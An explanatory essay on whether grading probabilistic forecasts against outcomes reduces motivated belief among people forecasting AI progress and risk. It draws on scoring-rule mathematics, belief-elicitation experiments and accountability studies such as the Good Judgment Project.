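# Does scoring forecasts against outcomes reduce motivated belief about AI risk?

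## What motivated belief is and how a forecast can be held to account

AI forecasting is the practice of estimating when AI systems will reach some level of ability, and how likely they are to do great harm. Nobody can look up the answers, so policymakers, investors and researchers rely on the judgment of people who follow the field closely. Many of those people have a stake in the answer, such as a job, a cause, a company, or years of public statements. To make such judgment more trustworthy, psychologists who study prediction have a standard proposal: write the forecasts down as probabilities and grade them once the results are in. Grading might make forecasters less influenced by their own interests. It might also just make their probabilities more accurate, or change what they are willing to say in public, without reducing that influence.

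For example, Ege Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term aim is to automate all valuable work in the economy. In November 2026 he debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI to start a nonprofit that warns about AI risk. They disagreed mainly about the chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly building better AI) will produce systems more competent than any human expert. Patel (2026), who hosted the debate, reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

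Both have a stake, but it isn't obvious which way Erdil's would push a forecast. A company that sells automation benefits if investors believe that automation is coming, but suffers if governments believe that an explosion is coming and intervene. If Erdil knew that someone would grade the 20% in January 2029 and publish the grade alongside those for a hundred of Erdil's other forecasts, Erdil might state a different number today. Erdil might also come to believe a different number, but either change could happen without the other.

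### Belief, report and error

A motivated belief is one that a person holds partly because it is pleasant, useful or shows loyalty, and not only because of the evidence. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) describes it as a trade-off, usually unconscious, between accuracy and desirability. The benefits can be emotional, since hope feels better than dread, or practical, since confidence keeps people working on long projects and believing their own pitch helps them convince others. To protect the belief, a person can avoid sources that might carry bad news, or hear the news and fail to update on it. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, denial makes life easier until the facts emerge and the believer suffers the consequences of the mistakes, which may never happen to a forecaster whom nobody grades.

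Bénabou and Tirole list three signs that distinguish motivated thinking from a mechanical error. It leans toward what the person wants to be true, intelligence doesn't correct it, and it comes with emotion, whereas someone who merely miscalculated has no reason to get angry at a correction. The claim about intelligence has held up least well. It relied partly on experiments in which the most numerate people were also the most self-serving about climate change and gun control. Seth Herd writes in *Motivated reasoning confirmation bias and AI risk theory* that those effects have not replicated, but adds that intelligence and subject knowledge don't usually reduce bias either.

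Four people could publicly give the same forecast, a 40% chance of AI outperforming every human expert by 2029, for different reasons. A chief executive privately thinks the chance is 10% but says 40% because investors are listening. This is motivated reporting, which means stating a forecast one does not believe because doing so brings some benefit. An engineer who gave up another career for this work has a motivated belief, sincerely held but reached by explaining away each disappointing result. An analyst made an honest error by fitting the wrong curve to the data. A researcher has seen test results from an unreleased model and knows more than outsiders do.

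The four forecasts look identical to an outsider, but the prospect of being scored affects them differently. The chief executive knows that the public number will probably lose points. The engineer expects 40% to score well and has no reason to change it.

### Who has something to lose

Critics of the AI companies say that their leaders exaggerate the danger to make the product sound powerful, to distract from present-day harms, or to get rules written that shut out smaller rivals. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, thinks these claims are clearly false, and the evidence for his view is decent. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause on leaving OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. His refusal is hard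 to explain as a sales pitch, but it is weaker evidence against motivated belief, because people will give up a lot to protect a belief that has become part of who they are. Not everyone with a financial stake in AI is alarmed, either. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

A similar argument followed when *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) attacked the case that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Its three authors founded Mechanize, and a commenter on a copy posted to the Effective Altruism Forum found it hard to take them in good faith, given their business. Another replied that the same doubt applies to the essay's main target, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction. That commenter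 put his pay at $600,000 a year and guessed that donations would fall sharply if MIRI declared the risk very low.

Barnett agreed that Yudkowsky had far less money at stake, but Barnett had been arguing against AI risk in public since at least 2023, before there was a company to profit from. Barnett also thinks that friends and colleagues shape people's views on AI risk much more than money does. Yudkowsky said that a donor had made a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, partly to leave Yudkowsky freer to change positions, and that MIRI had already changed its public mission sharply twice.

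Barnett's defence has the same gap as Alexander's. Money can't have caused a belief that came before it, but it can help that belief persist after the evidence stops supporting it. Apart from money, years of arguing one side in public give people a stake in that side, sceptics as much as those who warn of catastrophe. Funders have a similar stake, since nobody would enjoy learning that a cause they had paid for was unnecessary.

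Superforecasters, generalists who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, have no obvious reason to want AI to develop quickly or slowly, but they do have a record to protect. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers describe intelligence analysts and private-sector forecasters whose livelihoods depend on sounding bold without ever being caught in a flat mistake, and who manage this with phrases like "quite possible". A tournament that requires numbers prevents such vague wording, but forecasters can still reduce the risk of looking foolish by staying close to the historical average.

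### What it takes to grade a forecast

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe accountability as a matter of who must answer to whom for what. Under outcome accountability, forecasters answer for whether their forecasts came true; under process accountability, they answer for how well they reasoned, whatever the result. US intelligence agencies have leaned toward process accountability. A 2007 directive, for example, required analysts to describe the quality of their sources, express their uncertainty and consider alternatives. For Erdil, process accountability would mean defending the assumptions behind the 20% to a critical audience now, while outcome accountability would have to wait until 2029. Tetlock and Mellers note that accountability can change what analysts say they think, or how they actually think. Only a change in how they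 think could make a belief less motivated.

A scored forecast answers a question with set resolution rules, and the forecaster knows it will be graded. Resolution is the official decision on how the question turned out. A good question passes what Tetlock and Mellers call the clairvoyance test, which means a clairvoyant could say whether the event happens without asking what the question means. "More competent than any human expert" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask which experts, which tasks, and who decides. Erdil also expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store. That prediction comes much closer to passing, though someone would still have to choose the games and set a time limit.

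An unscored survey collects experts' opinions without grading the experts against the outcome. One example is the survey of 1,580 AI researchers that Alexander cites, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

Once enough scored forecasts resolve, we can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster says 70% on ten occasions and seven of the events happen, the match is perfect. But ten forecasts are weak evidence, because a forecaster whose "70%" events happen only half the time will still see seven or more out of ten happen about one time in six. A single forecast proves almost nothing, since events with a 20% chance sometimes happen.

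Forecasts can also be well calibrated but useless. Suppose two forecasters answer the same twenty questions, each about a different event, and fourteen of the events happen. One forecaster says 70% every time. The other says 90% for ten events, nine of which happen, and 50% for the other ten, five of which happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second gives anyone a reason to prepare for one event rather than another. Tetlock and Mellers use the term "discrimination" for the ability to tell more likely events from less likely ones, and they worry about calibrated forecasters who stay close to "minor shades of maybe".

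### Four ways that scoring could help

Scoring most directly discourages lying. Under a suitable score, such as the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 10% and says 40% should expect to do worse than by telling the truth. Tetlock and Mellers were thinking of analysts who exaggerate a threat because they fear that policymakers would otherwise ignore it. Such analysts can argue that underestimating an enemy is a far worse mistake than overestimating one, and anyone who thinks it safer to overstate AI risk than to understate it can use the same excuse. A score that weighs both errors equally removes that excuse, but it doesn't change what the forecaster believes. The penalty for a bad score also has to outweigh the gain from lying, and losing a place on a leaderboard is a small penalty compared with the gain from a funding round.

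Scoring may also make people think harder before they answer. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argue in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the prospect of being proved wrong soon is likely to suppress self-justification and encourage self-criticism. This could reduce motivated belief itself, and it fits Bénabou and Tirole's view that people give up comfortable beliefs when being wrong has worse consequences for them. But people can also put the extra effort into defending what they already believe. Herd describes an experiment by Taber and Lodge in which the people with the strongest views and most knowledge spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disliked, mostly finding fault with them, even though the experimenters had asked them to be objective.

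With feedback, a forecaster who keeps saying 90% about events that happen 60% of the time can learn to say 60%. Deadlines also make results harder to explain away, whereas unscored forecasters can use two defences that Tetlock and colleagues describe: it almost happened, or it will happen eventually. So feedback could reduce motivated beliefs as well as honest errors, but only if it is repeated. Tetlock and Mellers contrast drone strikes, which offer many chances to learn, with the succession in North Korea, which doesn't. Forecasts of AI test results are more like the drone strikes, but forecasts of an AI catastrophe are not.

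Finally, scoring changes who does the forecasting. The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community began in 2011, put its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams each year. In the second year, those teams beat the accuracy goals the sponsor had set for the fourth year. Promoting the best forecasters improves the group's answers without changing anyone's mind. Scoring can also deter people from taking part. For an earlier study of 284 experts, Tetlock had to promise anonymity before wary professionals would join. If the people with the most to lose stay out, a scored group will look less biased than an unscored one even though scoring has changed nobody's beliefs.

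### Why a number does not reveal a motive

A forecaster's errors don't by themselves show what the forecaster wanted to be true. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters were among those who underestimated it most, while AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Inferring motive from error would therefore mean suspecting the superforecasters of motivated belief more than the company leaders.

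Who enters a field can also tilt its forecasts with no motive at work. Optimists about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, according to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, so expert forecasts should put human-level AI too early even if every expert is sincere. (In Todd's comparison the experts erred the other way and expected progress to be too slow.)

More data alone would not remove the difficulty. Herd reports a formal proof by the political scientist Andrew Little that covers cases where researchers don't know people's prior beliefs and have only a stand-in for their motives, such as party membership. In these cases, for any pattern of motivated belief, some unmotivated reasoner with different prior beliefs would state exactly the same beliefs. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand make the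 related argument that the standard study designs often undermine causal inference. Working at an AI lab is the same sort of stand-in, because it goes along with a motive but also with different training, colleagues and information.

Experimenters can get around this by assigning the motive themselves. In a 2002 study that Herd describes, about half the participants looked properly for evidence against a claim when it implied that they might die early, compared with about 15% otherwise. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, vary the order in which people receive information. An unbiased learner should reach the same conclusion whatever the order, so a difference suggests that something heard early changed how the person wanted to interpret the rest.

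Improvement is just as hard to interpret. Tetlock and colleagues report that the Good Judgment Project's biggest gain, about 35% over simple averaging, came from a formula that combined people's forecasts and pushed the result toward 0 or 1. Recruitment, training and teamwork each added roughly 10%. The formula made the final answer more accurate without changing any forecaster's beliefs. Even one person's excellent record can hide motivated belief, if it rests on a hundred questions about elections and oil prices and only their three forecasts about their own employer are biased.

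Researchers cannot randomly assign people to found an AI company or spend a decade warning about one, so most evidence about AI forecasters compares people who chose their own stakes, often because of what they already believed.

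## How a score penalises a biased answer

The chief executive who believes 10% and says 40% should expect to lose points, but only if the organisers use a suitable formula. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Some rules that seem reasonable are not proper. Suppose forecasters earn one point for each percentage point they assign to the actual outcome. Someone who believes 60% and says 60% earns 60 points if the event happens and 40 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 52. Saying 100% would earn 100 points or nothing, for an expected score of 60, so this rule rewards exaggeration.

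### Two rules that reward honesty

The Brier score avoids this by squaring the gap between forecast and outcome. If a forecaster states a probability r, the score is (1 − r)² when the event happens and r² when it doesn't, and lower is better. A forecaster who believes the probability is p therefore expects a score of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The rest, (r − p)², is the expected penalty for saying r while believing p. It is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, which makes the rule proper. For example, someone who believes the probability is 20% and says so expects a score of 0.16. If they say 5%, they expect 0.1825, so the understatement adds 0.0225 to their expected score.

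Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is −ln r if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. In other words, it depends on how much probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The expected penalty is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and its slope as r changes is (r − p)/(r(1 − r)). That slope is negative when r is below p and positive when r is above it, so the penalty is lowest at r = p and this rule is proper too. The expected cost of a misstatement is

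p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Believing 20% and saying 5% costs about 0.14 nats.

### Why small probabilities barely count

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert at 3%. No one could score these forecasts if extinction happened, but the numbers can illustrate how scoring rules treat a disagreement between probabilities near zero.

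A forecaster who believes the experts' 3% but states the superforecasters' 0.38% incurs an expected Brier penalty of 0.0262 squared, or about 0.0007, and an expected logarithmic penalty of about 0.036 nats. (Nothing suggests that the superforecasters themselves were doing this.) Compared with the understatement from 20% to 5%, the Brier penalty is 33 times smaller, but the logarithmic penalty is only four times smaller. The Brier penalty depends entirely on the gap in percentage points, which is small here. The logarithmic penalty also depends on the ratio, and 3% is almost eight times 0.38%.

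An eightfold difference in the chance of extinction could change what a government decides to do, but a forecaster would hardly notice a penalty of 0.0007 in an average Brier score, and might not even incur it. On twenty independent questions, each with a true chance of 3%, there is a 54% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the understated forecasts score better on every question. The logarithmic rule also favours the lower number whenever nothing happens. It penalises the occasional surprise far more heavily, but under either rule luck would take hundreds of such questions to average out. The logarithmic penalty for saying 0% about something that then happens is infinite, so organisers have to set a floor.

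People's estimates of small probabilities can also be very unstable. In a survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute, asking for extinction risks as odds rather than percentages made the estimates a million times lower. The size of the effect surprised a member of the institute's staff, who nevertheless expected it to be weaker among the tournament's participants. If someone believes 3% but gives an answer a million times lower, their expected Brier penalty rises by only 0.0009, so they have very little incentive to work out which of the two numbers they mean.

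### What the score has to compete with

A proper rule makes honesty the best policy if the score is all that the forecaster cares about. Here is a simple model, with made-up numbers, of what happens when it isn't. A forecaster believes p and gains m for each unit by which the stated forecast r rises, perhaps because investors like high numbers. The score matters to them with a weight of L, and s is the chance that anyone ever scores the forecast. They want to maximise

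m × r − L × s × (r − p)²

Setting the slope to zero gives a best report of p + m/(2Ls), capped at 1. Suppose p = 0.2, m = 0.1 and L = 1, so that moving the forecast from 0 to 100% is worth a tenth as much as moving from the worst possible Brier score to a perfect one. The best report is then 25% if scoring is certain, 70% if the chance of scoring is one in ten, and 100% if the chance is below about one in sixteen.

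Even certain scoring doesn't produce complete honesty here. A small exaggeration brings a gain in proportion to its size, whereas its cost grows with the square, so the first step away from the truth is almost free. Raising the stakes shrinks the exaggeration without ever removing it. (Prizes for finishing first can add a separate reason to exaggerate.)

The model also handles small probabilities badly, because a forecaster who is certain to be scored shifts their answer by five points whatever they believe. Someone who gains from sounding calm would turn a belief of 20% into 15%, and a belief of 3% into zero. Under the logarithmic rule with the same settings, the person who believes 3% would say about 2.7%. Even if that score mattered only a tenth as much to them, they would say 1.5%.

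A forecaster can also have a stake in the event itself, rather than in the number they announce. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) describes this as perhaps the biggest pitfall of paying people for their beliefs, because truthful reporting requires that they value the reward equally whether or not the event happens. For example, an AI company employee might hold shares that will be worth a fortune if a system arrives on time. An extra $100 would matter less to them in that case, because they would already be rich. If they would care half as much about the reward when the system arrives on time, and believe the chance of that is 20%, their best report under a quadratic rule is 11%. The low report insures them against the system not arriving on time, and nobody grading the forecast could tell it from a sincere 11%.

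### When the forecaster believes the biased answer

The model takes the belief p as given, so it covers only how people report their beliefs. The engineer from the earlier example, who has explained away every disappointing result, sincerely believes 40%. Suppose that an impartial reading of the same evidence gives 20%. At that probability, saying 40% makes the engineer's expected Brier score 0.04 worse than saying 20% would. But the engineer, believing 40%, expects to score worse by saying 20%. A proper rule will therefore elicit the biased number very reliably. It can reduce the bias only if the prospect of being scored affects the belief while it is forming.

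Some economic theories imply that scoring forecasts could reduce motivated belief. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) assume that people enjoy looking forward to good things. An investor who overestimates next year's returns is happier today but makes worse decisions. In their model, people hold the beliefs that best balance this pleasure against the harm from worse decisions. When a bias is small, the benefit is usually proportional to its size and the harm to its square, so some optimism nearly always leaves people better off. The arithmetic resembles that of the exaggerating forecaster, but Brunnermeier and Parker assume that the bias is unconscious and that people can't work backwards from it to the true odds.

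They suggest that people start with optimistic expectations ("This paper will be easy to write") and think harder when a mistake would have serious consequences. If so, scoring could make the engineer's belief less biased even if the engineer never notices the bias. They admit that this account of the brain is speculative, but support it by pointing out that weather forecasters and oddsmakers make very accurate predictions. This is weak evidence about people who have built a career on their answer, because a weather forecaster has no personal interest in tomorrow being sunny.

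The theory also fits some AI beliefs better than others. It explains why somebody would overestimate the chance that their investment pays off or that a dangerous technology will turn out fine, but not why anyone would want to believe in a catastrophe. The practical and social benefits of holding that belief are a more plausible reason.

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people are more tempted to deny bad news the more they have invested in something the news would devalue. For an AI researcher, that investment could include a decade of specialised training. To deter denial, a score in 2040 has to outweigh a benefit that the researcher enjoys every day until then.

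Paying people for accuracy may not prevent biased predictions, even over a few hours. In a 1995 experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe, pairs of participants read the same file about a traffic-accident lawsuit and could earn money by correctly predicting the judge's ruling. Their predictions diverged widely when they knew before reading which side they would represent, and were much closer together when they learned it afterwards. The money evidently didn't stop those who already knew their side from reading the file as advocates.

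Feedback doesn't always correct motivated belief either. Bénabou and Tirole cite a mathematical result by Gottlieb in which people keep failing to learn bad news even though they receive feedback in every period, forever. But a scored forecast reliably leaves a written record, which helps because people tend to misremember in their own favour. In another experiment they describe, people answered four questions from an IQ test and were paid if they could correctly recall two months later how they had done. They were six times as likely to remember a wrong answer as correct as to make the opposite mistake. A dated record of a 40% forecast keeps the forecaster from remembering it as 15%, though the forecaster can still make excuses for it.

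### Whether explaining the rule makes people more truthful

Scoring can discourage biased answers only if forecasters understand that honesty gives them the best expected score. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether showing people a proper scoring rule in detail makes them more truthful. Students in Pittsburgh saw two urns, learned the probability that the experimenters had picked the red one, such as 2 in 10, and then had to state that probability. Since the answer was on the screen, any other number was a false report.

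The students could win $8, and their chance of winning followed the Brier formula. Economists often pay people in chances to win a fixed prize, rather than in cash, so that dislike of risk doesn't distort their answers. The experimenters told all the students that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. One group of 60 also saw exactly how each possible answer would change that chance, and another group of 60 did not.

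The students who saw the details gave false reports 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who didn't. When the true probability wasn't 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. Much of the difference came from answers that moved toward 50%, which made up 28.3% of reports in the informed group and 5.8% in the other. After each round, students in a third group saw only the chance of winning that their answers had earned. At first they gave false reports about as often as the uninformed group, but by the last two rounds 34% of their reports were false.

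This is partly because a small misstatement barely lowers the overall chance of winning. A student who knows that the chance of red is 80% but says 70% loses 5 percentage points of winning chance if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue, so the overall chance falls only from 84% to 83%. Some students seem to have accepted a slightly lower overall chance in return for a better one if the less likely urn came up. One explained staying at 50% by pointing out that it gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. A calculator that worked out the overall chance reduced false reports to 32.5%, still well above the rate among students who had seen no details. The plain quadratic rule, which pays in money, produced a similar pattern, with 39.2% false reports among people who saw the incentives and 25.6% among those who didn't.

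Danz and colleagues then looked at a belief that people might be motivated to hold. They had students compete at adding numbers in groups of four and estimate their own chance of having come first. Among students who weren't given the details of the scoring rule, men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than those of women who had performed equally well. Among those who were, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. The gap probably shrank because answers moved toward the middle, not because scoring cured the men's overconfidence. A scored tournament could make AI company staff and their critics appear to agree more for the same reason, without changing what either side believes.

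Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report* and confirmed the pull toward the middle, but the same data can't show whether it would appear elsewhere. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review many such experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful answers.

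Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, found much less of a problem. They asked students in Ohio for the chance of drawing red from a jar in which 12 of the 20 marbles were red, and 96.6% of those who saw the payoffs answered correctly, compared with 92.1% of those who didn't. On a coin toss, those who saw the payoffs did worse, with 84.8% answering correctly, compared with 93.7% of the others. Healy and Kagel also put people in teams of two and read their chat messages for signs of deliberate misreporting. Under the same kind of rule that Danz and colleagues had used, 8 of the 61 teams gave at least one answer that differed from a belief they had stated. In a talk on the research, Healy attributed most errors to mistakes and to people often having no precise belief to report.

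Healy and Kagel suspect that the Pittsburgh software contributed to the errors. Students had to click on a slider, which makes it harder to give an exact answer than typing a number, and the software may have displayed the true probability too small. The two teams' results still support similar instructions. Healy and Kagel recommend explaining the rule at the start, telling people that the truth pays best, and keeping payoff figures off the screen where they answer. When Danz and colleagues tried something close to this, the rate of false reports was 24.5%, not significantly different from the rate with no details. They were still uneasy about this approach, because the incentives are supposed to work because people understand them.

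Healy and Kagel also tried the improper rule that gives one point per percentage point, with points that raised the chance of winning a prize. On the jar question, saying 100% would have given people the best chance of winning, but 89.8% of individuals and all the teams gave the true answer of 60%. On another question, one participant who had clearly worked out that extreme answers scored best nevertheless agreed with a teammate on 30%. Most people in the experiment were apparently honest without needing a proper rule. But their reputation and funding didn't depend on the answers, so in the model of the exaggerating forecaster their m was close to zero.

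## Experiments that made people answer for results

In the scoring experiments, most students had little reason to care what anyone thought of their answers. Psychologists who study accountability give some participants a reason by telling them they will have to explain their judgments to someone. They promise the rest that nobody will trace their answers to them. Participants are assigned to the two groups at random, so a difference between the groups shows the effect of accountability.

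### When having to justify a judgment helps

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. People need to learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion. They also need an audience whose views they don't know, and which is well informed, wants accuracy, and cares more about their reasoning than their answer. These conditions work mostly by removing easier options, such as agreeing with what the audience is known to think or looking for ways to defend a position already taken. Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that accountability nearly always affects how people make decisions, but not always for the better.

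In a 1987 experiment by Tetlock and Kim, participants predicted how other people had answered a personality test. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) report in *Accountability* that participants who expected to justify their predictions made more accurate ones and had more realistic confidence in them. So accountability can improve calibration, at least when predictors have no stake in the answer, as in this experiment.

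*Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, by Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, reports experiments on something people care about, how well they write. In one, 77 students wrote a page on whether the United States should explore Mars and then graded their own essays. About half expected to spend ten minutes defending their grades to a graduate student who had won writing awards, while the others believed their grades were confidential. On a nine-point scale, the accountable students gave themselves an average of 6.31, compared with 6.82 for the others. The difference was about half the step from a B to a B minus and only just statistically significant. In further experiments, the researchers traced the effect to being identifiable, which led students to expect an evaluation and to think about their weaknesses.

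This is closer to motivated belief than the personality test, because the students wanted a particular answer to be true. But a student who privately thought the essay deserved a B might have written B minus to avoid looking vain in front of an expert. Sedikides and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't show whether students changed their private opinions or only how they presented themselves. Similarly, when a forecaster makes a prediction less confident before publishing it, readers can't tell whether the forecaster's belief changed.

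### Known audiences and public positions

Accountability affects people differently when they know their audience's views or have already committed to a position. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. One group was promised confidentiality. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Within each group, some people wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies and others afterwards.

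People who knew the politics of the person they had to answer to shifted their stated opinions in that direction. Those who didn't know, and hadn't yet committed themselves, thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections. Once people had written down their ratings, though, accountability mostly led to "defensive bolstering", in which they produced reasons why they had been right.

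Like the people who rated the policies first, Kokotajlo and Erdil have already taken positions, but theirs are public and years old. They also know what their colleagues think. A graduate student who has never published a numerical forecast is closer to the people whose thinking improved, so organisers who want self-criticism should collect forecasts before the forecasters have a position to defend.

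*Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which staff from several advertising agencies discussed an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt they had to answer to, instead of the most accurate information. At an AI company those people might be investors or teammates, and at a nonprofit that warns about AI they might be donors.

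The most direct objection to scoring is that people who answer for results can become more attached to their mistakes. Tetlock and Mellers cite a 1992 study by Simonson and Staw on sunk costs, meaning money or effort that can't be recovered. Participants who had to answer for how their decisions turned out were more inclined to keep funding a failing choice than those who had to answer for how they made them. Tetlock and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Fox and Staw, in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

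An expert who has told everyone that AI will automate most office work by 2027 may feel similar pressure as 2027 approaches. But backing down is easier in a forecasting tournament than in a boardroom. A manager who cancels a project admits the loss at once and gets nothing in return, whereas a forecaster who cuts a probability from 60% to 30% because the evidence has changed can expect a better score from that day on. This only helps if the expert cares more about the score than about appearing consistent, and an expert known for one big prediction may not.

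### When more thought makes predictions worse

Accountable people can make worse predictions because they are trying harder, even when they have no position to defend. Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 students to predict, among other things, the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. They told participants that the college average was about 3.0 and asked them to predict that figure if they had no useful information. Some participants expected an interview about how they had formed their impressions.

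When participants knew only how many hours Robert studied, the accountable ones predicted grades that differed from the average by 0.62 points, and those who weren't accountable by 0.58. Other participants also read irrelevant facts, for example that Robert played tennis a few times a month and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. These facts moved predictions closer to the average, which psychologists call the dilution effect. The difference fell to 0.32 without accountability and to 0.11 with it, so accountable participants' predictions hardly depended on the hours of study. One participant took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, and so of poor grades. The results were similar when participants judged whether a psychotherapy patient was likely to be a child abuser.

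When the additional facts were relevant and supported the same conclusion, the accountable participants made more extreme predictions than the others (0.78 points from the average, compared with 0.67), so they weren't just being cautious. They used more of whatever information they received but were no better at recognising which of it was useful.

AI forecasters see plenty of irrelevant information, such as product demos, rumours and screenshots of a chatbot failing at a trivial task. If accountability makes them give weight to all of it, their forecasts will move toward the middle, which is another way optimists and pessimists could falsely appear to agree. The students couldn't discover their mistake because they made their predictions in a single session and never saw Robert's grades. But forecasters who keep moving toward the middle when they shouldn't will eventually see it in their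 scores.

### Judging the reasoning or judging the result

For a long time, laboratory research favoured process accountability. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen conclude from it that evaluating people on how they reach a judgment helps in a range of tasks, while evaluating them on outcomes has mostly had harmful side effects. They add that this may be true only of tasks that require people to weigh all the available information, which fits the results for the predictions about Robert. Outcome accountability gives people a reason to do well without telling them how. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, who ran one of the experiments, compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

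Tetlock and Mellers give other reasons to be wary of grading analysts by their results. It can be unfair, since analysts may reason well and still be unlucky. It can encourage them to stay close to the consensus, because an employer is unlikely to fire everyone for the same mistake. It also gives people a reason to manipulate the measure. When the food company Heinz paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose each year, some managers changed the dates of shipments and paid early for services to produce a steady rise. Managers of analysts could similarly inflate accuracy scores by adding easy questions. Finally, if a government acts on a forecast of an AI disaster and prevents it, the forecaster will look wrong. Similarly, people still argue about whether the Y2K computer bug was ever a serious danger.

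Process accountability, however, can turn into a ritual in which analysts focus on looking rigorous to their superiors. It also lets those superiors decide what counts as good reasoning. According to Tetlock and Mellers, an important advantage of outcome accountability is that it protects dissenters, who may suffer for an unpopular forecast now but can point to the record later. An engineer who thinks their company's timeline is too short, when everyone else there believes it, has more to gain from a scored forecast than from having those colleagues review their reasoning.

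Until the mid-2010s, the experiments couldn't settle this for forecasting. Nearly all of them lasted one session, so participants had little chance to learn from results. The experimenters also knew the right answers and could specify good methods in advance. Forecasters of world politics or AI progress have to work out which methods work while the world changes and luck affects every result.

### Ten months of graded forecasts

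Researchers from the Good Judgment Project tested the two kinds of accountability in the fourth year of the intelligence community's tournament, from August 2014 to June 2015. They randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to answer for accuracy, for reasoning or for both. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams. The questions had deadlines and clear resolution rules, such as whether Russia would officially annex more Ukrainian territory before January 2015. Forecasters could change their answers until a question resolved. The researchers scored the forecasts on 135 questions.

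Before being assigned to groups, everyone took a 90-minute forecasting course. Among other things, it taught them to look up how often similar events had happened and to review their past mistakes. The outcome group then received accuracy scores and rankings about three times a month, as questions resolved.

The process group received a monthly score from 0 to 100 for the quality of their forecasting process. Half of the score came from behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often, linking to sources and clicking on news stories. The other half came from trained forecasters, an average of about eleven per explanation, who rated each written explanation for its usefulness and its use of the course material. Members of the process group learned how the questions had turned out but didn't see their accuracy scores until the season ended. In the hybrid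 group, accuracy and process each counted for half.

The researchers also ran a separate platform with the same questions for forecasters who were not among the 1,850. Some were held accountable for their accuracy, and others had no accountability or feedback. The table gives the Brier score of each group's average forecast. These scores run from 0 to 2 because the researchers summed the squared errors for both outcomes, so each score is twice what it would be on the scale used earlier.

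| Platform | Training | What forecasters answered for | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 90 minutes | Accuracy | 0.277 |
| Main | 90 minutes | Accuracy and process | 0.297 |
| Main | 90 minutes | Process | 0.330 |
| Main | None | Accuracy | 0.269 |
| Separate | About 15 minutes | Accuracy | 0.282 |
| Separate | None | Nothing | 0.411 |

The trained outcome group scored about the same as someone who, on yes-or-no questions, always gave a 63% probability to what then happened. The equivalent probability was 59% for the process group and 55% for the group with no accountability, which is not much better than a coin toss.

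Outcome and process accountability differed by 0.23 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a small effect. Process and hybrid accountability differed by 0.15, and outcome accountability differed from no accountability by 0.49.

The gap between process and outcome forecasters was much smaller for individuals than for the groups' average forecasts. In the researchers' statistical model, individual process forecasters scored only 0.018 worse. There was no significant difference when the researchers measured error as the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square. Hybrid and outcome forecasters were about equally accurate by either measure. An average forecast can improve more than the individual forecasts in it, because their errors may cancel out better, so the 0.05 gap between the groups' averages overstates how much accountability changed a typical person's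 judgment.

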